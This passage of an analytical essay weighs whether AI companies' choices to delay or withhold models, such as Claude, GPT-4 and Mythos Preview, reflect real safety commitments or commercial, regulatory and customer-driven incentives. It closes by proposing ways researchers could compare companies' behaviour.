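Giving up revenue for safety should be better evidence, if nothing else explains the decision. In Anthropic's earliest example, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but didn't release it until March 2023. It says it didn't want to speed up the race. In hindsight, it may have given up the chance to become the household name that OpenAI became. But few people expected chatbots to become so popular so quickly, so the loss Anthropic knowingly accepted was probably much smaller. A young company would also have struggled to find the staff and computers to serve millions of users.

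Companies without a special mission held back models as well. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT appeared. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google's executives had told employees a flawed chatbot could damage the company's reputation. Two months later, with ChatGPT spreading rapidly, Google announced a chatbot based on LaMDA. Its caution seems to have depended on having no serious rival. In 2023 Meta withheld Voicebox, a model that imitates voices, because of the risk of misuse, but it had no large business selling synthetic speech, so it gave up little.

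OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Some of that work also made the model more accurate and easier to direct, which customers would pay for. OpenAI could still sell its older models in the meantime.

The most striking case from 2026 is Anthropic's decision not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for as little as $50. Anthropic had a finished product that many businesses would have wanted. But a general release could have led to lawsuits and government intervention, Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to serve everyone, and withholding a model because it is too powerful is good advertising.

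A company with no commitment to safety might therefore have done the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of committed companies and 50 percent of uncommitted ones would have restricted such a model. An observer who was 50 percent confident that Anthropic is committed should then be about 62 percent confident after the decision. That increase is far smaller than in the first section's example of a costly decision, where confidence rose to 86 percent.

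The US government, not the companies, imposed some of the restrictions in 2026. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with stronger safeguards, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The companies lost sales, but these episodes are evidence of the government's fears rather than of what the companies were willing to give up.

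Anthropic's November pause and the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee obtained were voluntary, but no public evidence shows that either company lost much from any of them. Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's terms is harder to explain by self-interest, though it concerned a customer rather than a model release.

### What else could explain the differences

Rich companies can afford more safety staff and better documentation. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, met 74 percent of the White House indicators on average, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Money can't be the whole explanation, because Apple, which is far richer than Anthropic was in 2024, came last, although it had signed the commitments only five months before the researchers stopped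 collecting evidence.

Regulation probably explains why some companies have safety frameworks at all. The Future of Life Institute notes that five developers, including xAI and Meta, published or expanded theirs as American and European legal deadlines approached. Those laws can't easily explain why Anthropic scores higher than xAI, since both companies have to follow them. Regulation could explain some differences between countries, and the institute attributes the Chinese developers' grades largely to China's rules.

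Differences in customers more plausibly explain the gap between Anthropic and its American rivals. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, which want agents they can trust with their files and accounts. Meta depends on advertisers, who may care little about how well it protects a model from foreign spies. If Meta sold mainly to banks and hospitals, it might publish the same policies as Anthropic without any change in its leaders' intentions.

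Companies may also promise only what they already do. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first companies to sign the White House pledge scored higher because their practices already matched it better. If so, a promise could help identify careful companies without changing how they behave.

Precautions that customers hardly notice can help separate these explanations. If intentions matter, companies with a strong mission should be furthest ahead on protecting their weights from state-backed thieves, or on testing models before their own staff use them. The evidence so far is mixed. In the White House study, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft tied for first on protecting weights, although Microsoft was not founded on any special promise about AI. Microsoft sells cloud computing, however, so it has a commercial reason to appear secure. The AI Safety Index also reports that OpenAI completed some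 outside testing only after many of its staff had begun using the model.

Researchers could also compare companies before and after one of them changes a promise. Suppose Anthropic tested each model for an average of 60 days before it dropped its promise to pause and 40 days afterwards, while similar rivals went from 60 to 55. The rivals' drop suggests that 5 of Anthropic's 20 lost days had industry-wide causes, so up to 15 might be due to the change in policy. Researchers would have to rule out other changes at Anthropic around the same time that could have shortened testing, such as better automated tests.

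The most direct comparison would record what each company did when its own staff warned against a profitable release. Researchers would have to compare cases where the warnings were similarly serious and a delay would cost a similar share of revenue, and note whether a rival was about to launch. Even if a company with strong commitments delayed six of ten such releases and another company delayed only one, the difference might come from their customers rather than their intentions, so the comparison would need more than two companies. Embedded evaluators could collect these records at Anthropic and OpenAI if the companies allowed it, but researchers would need the same access to Meta and xAI.
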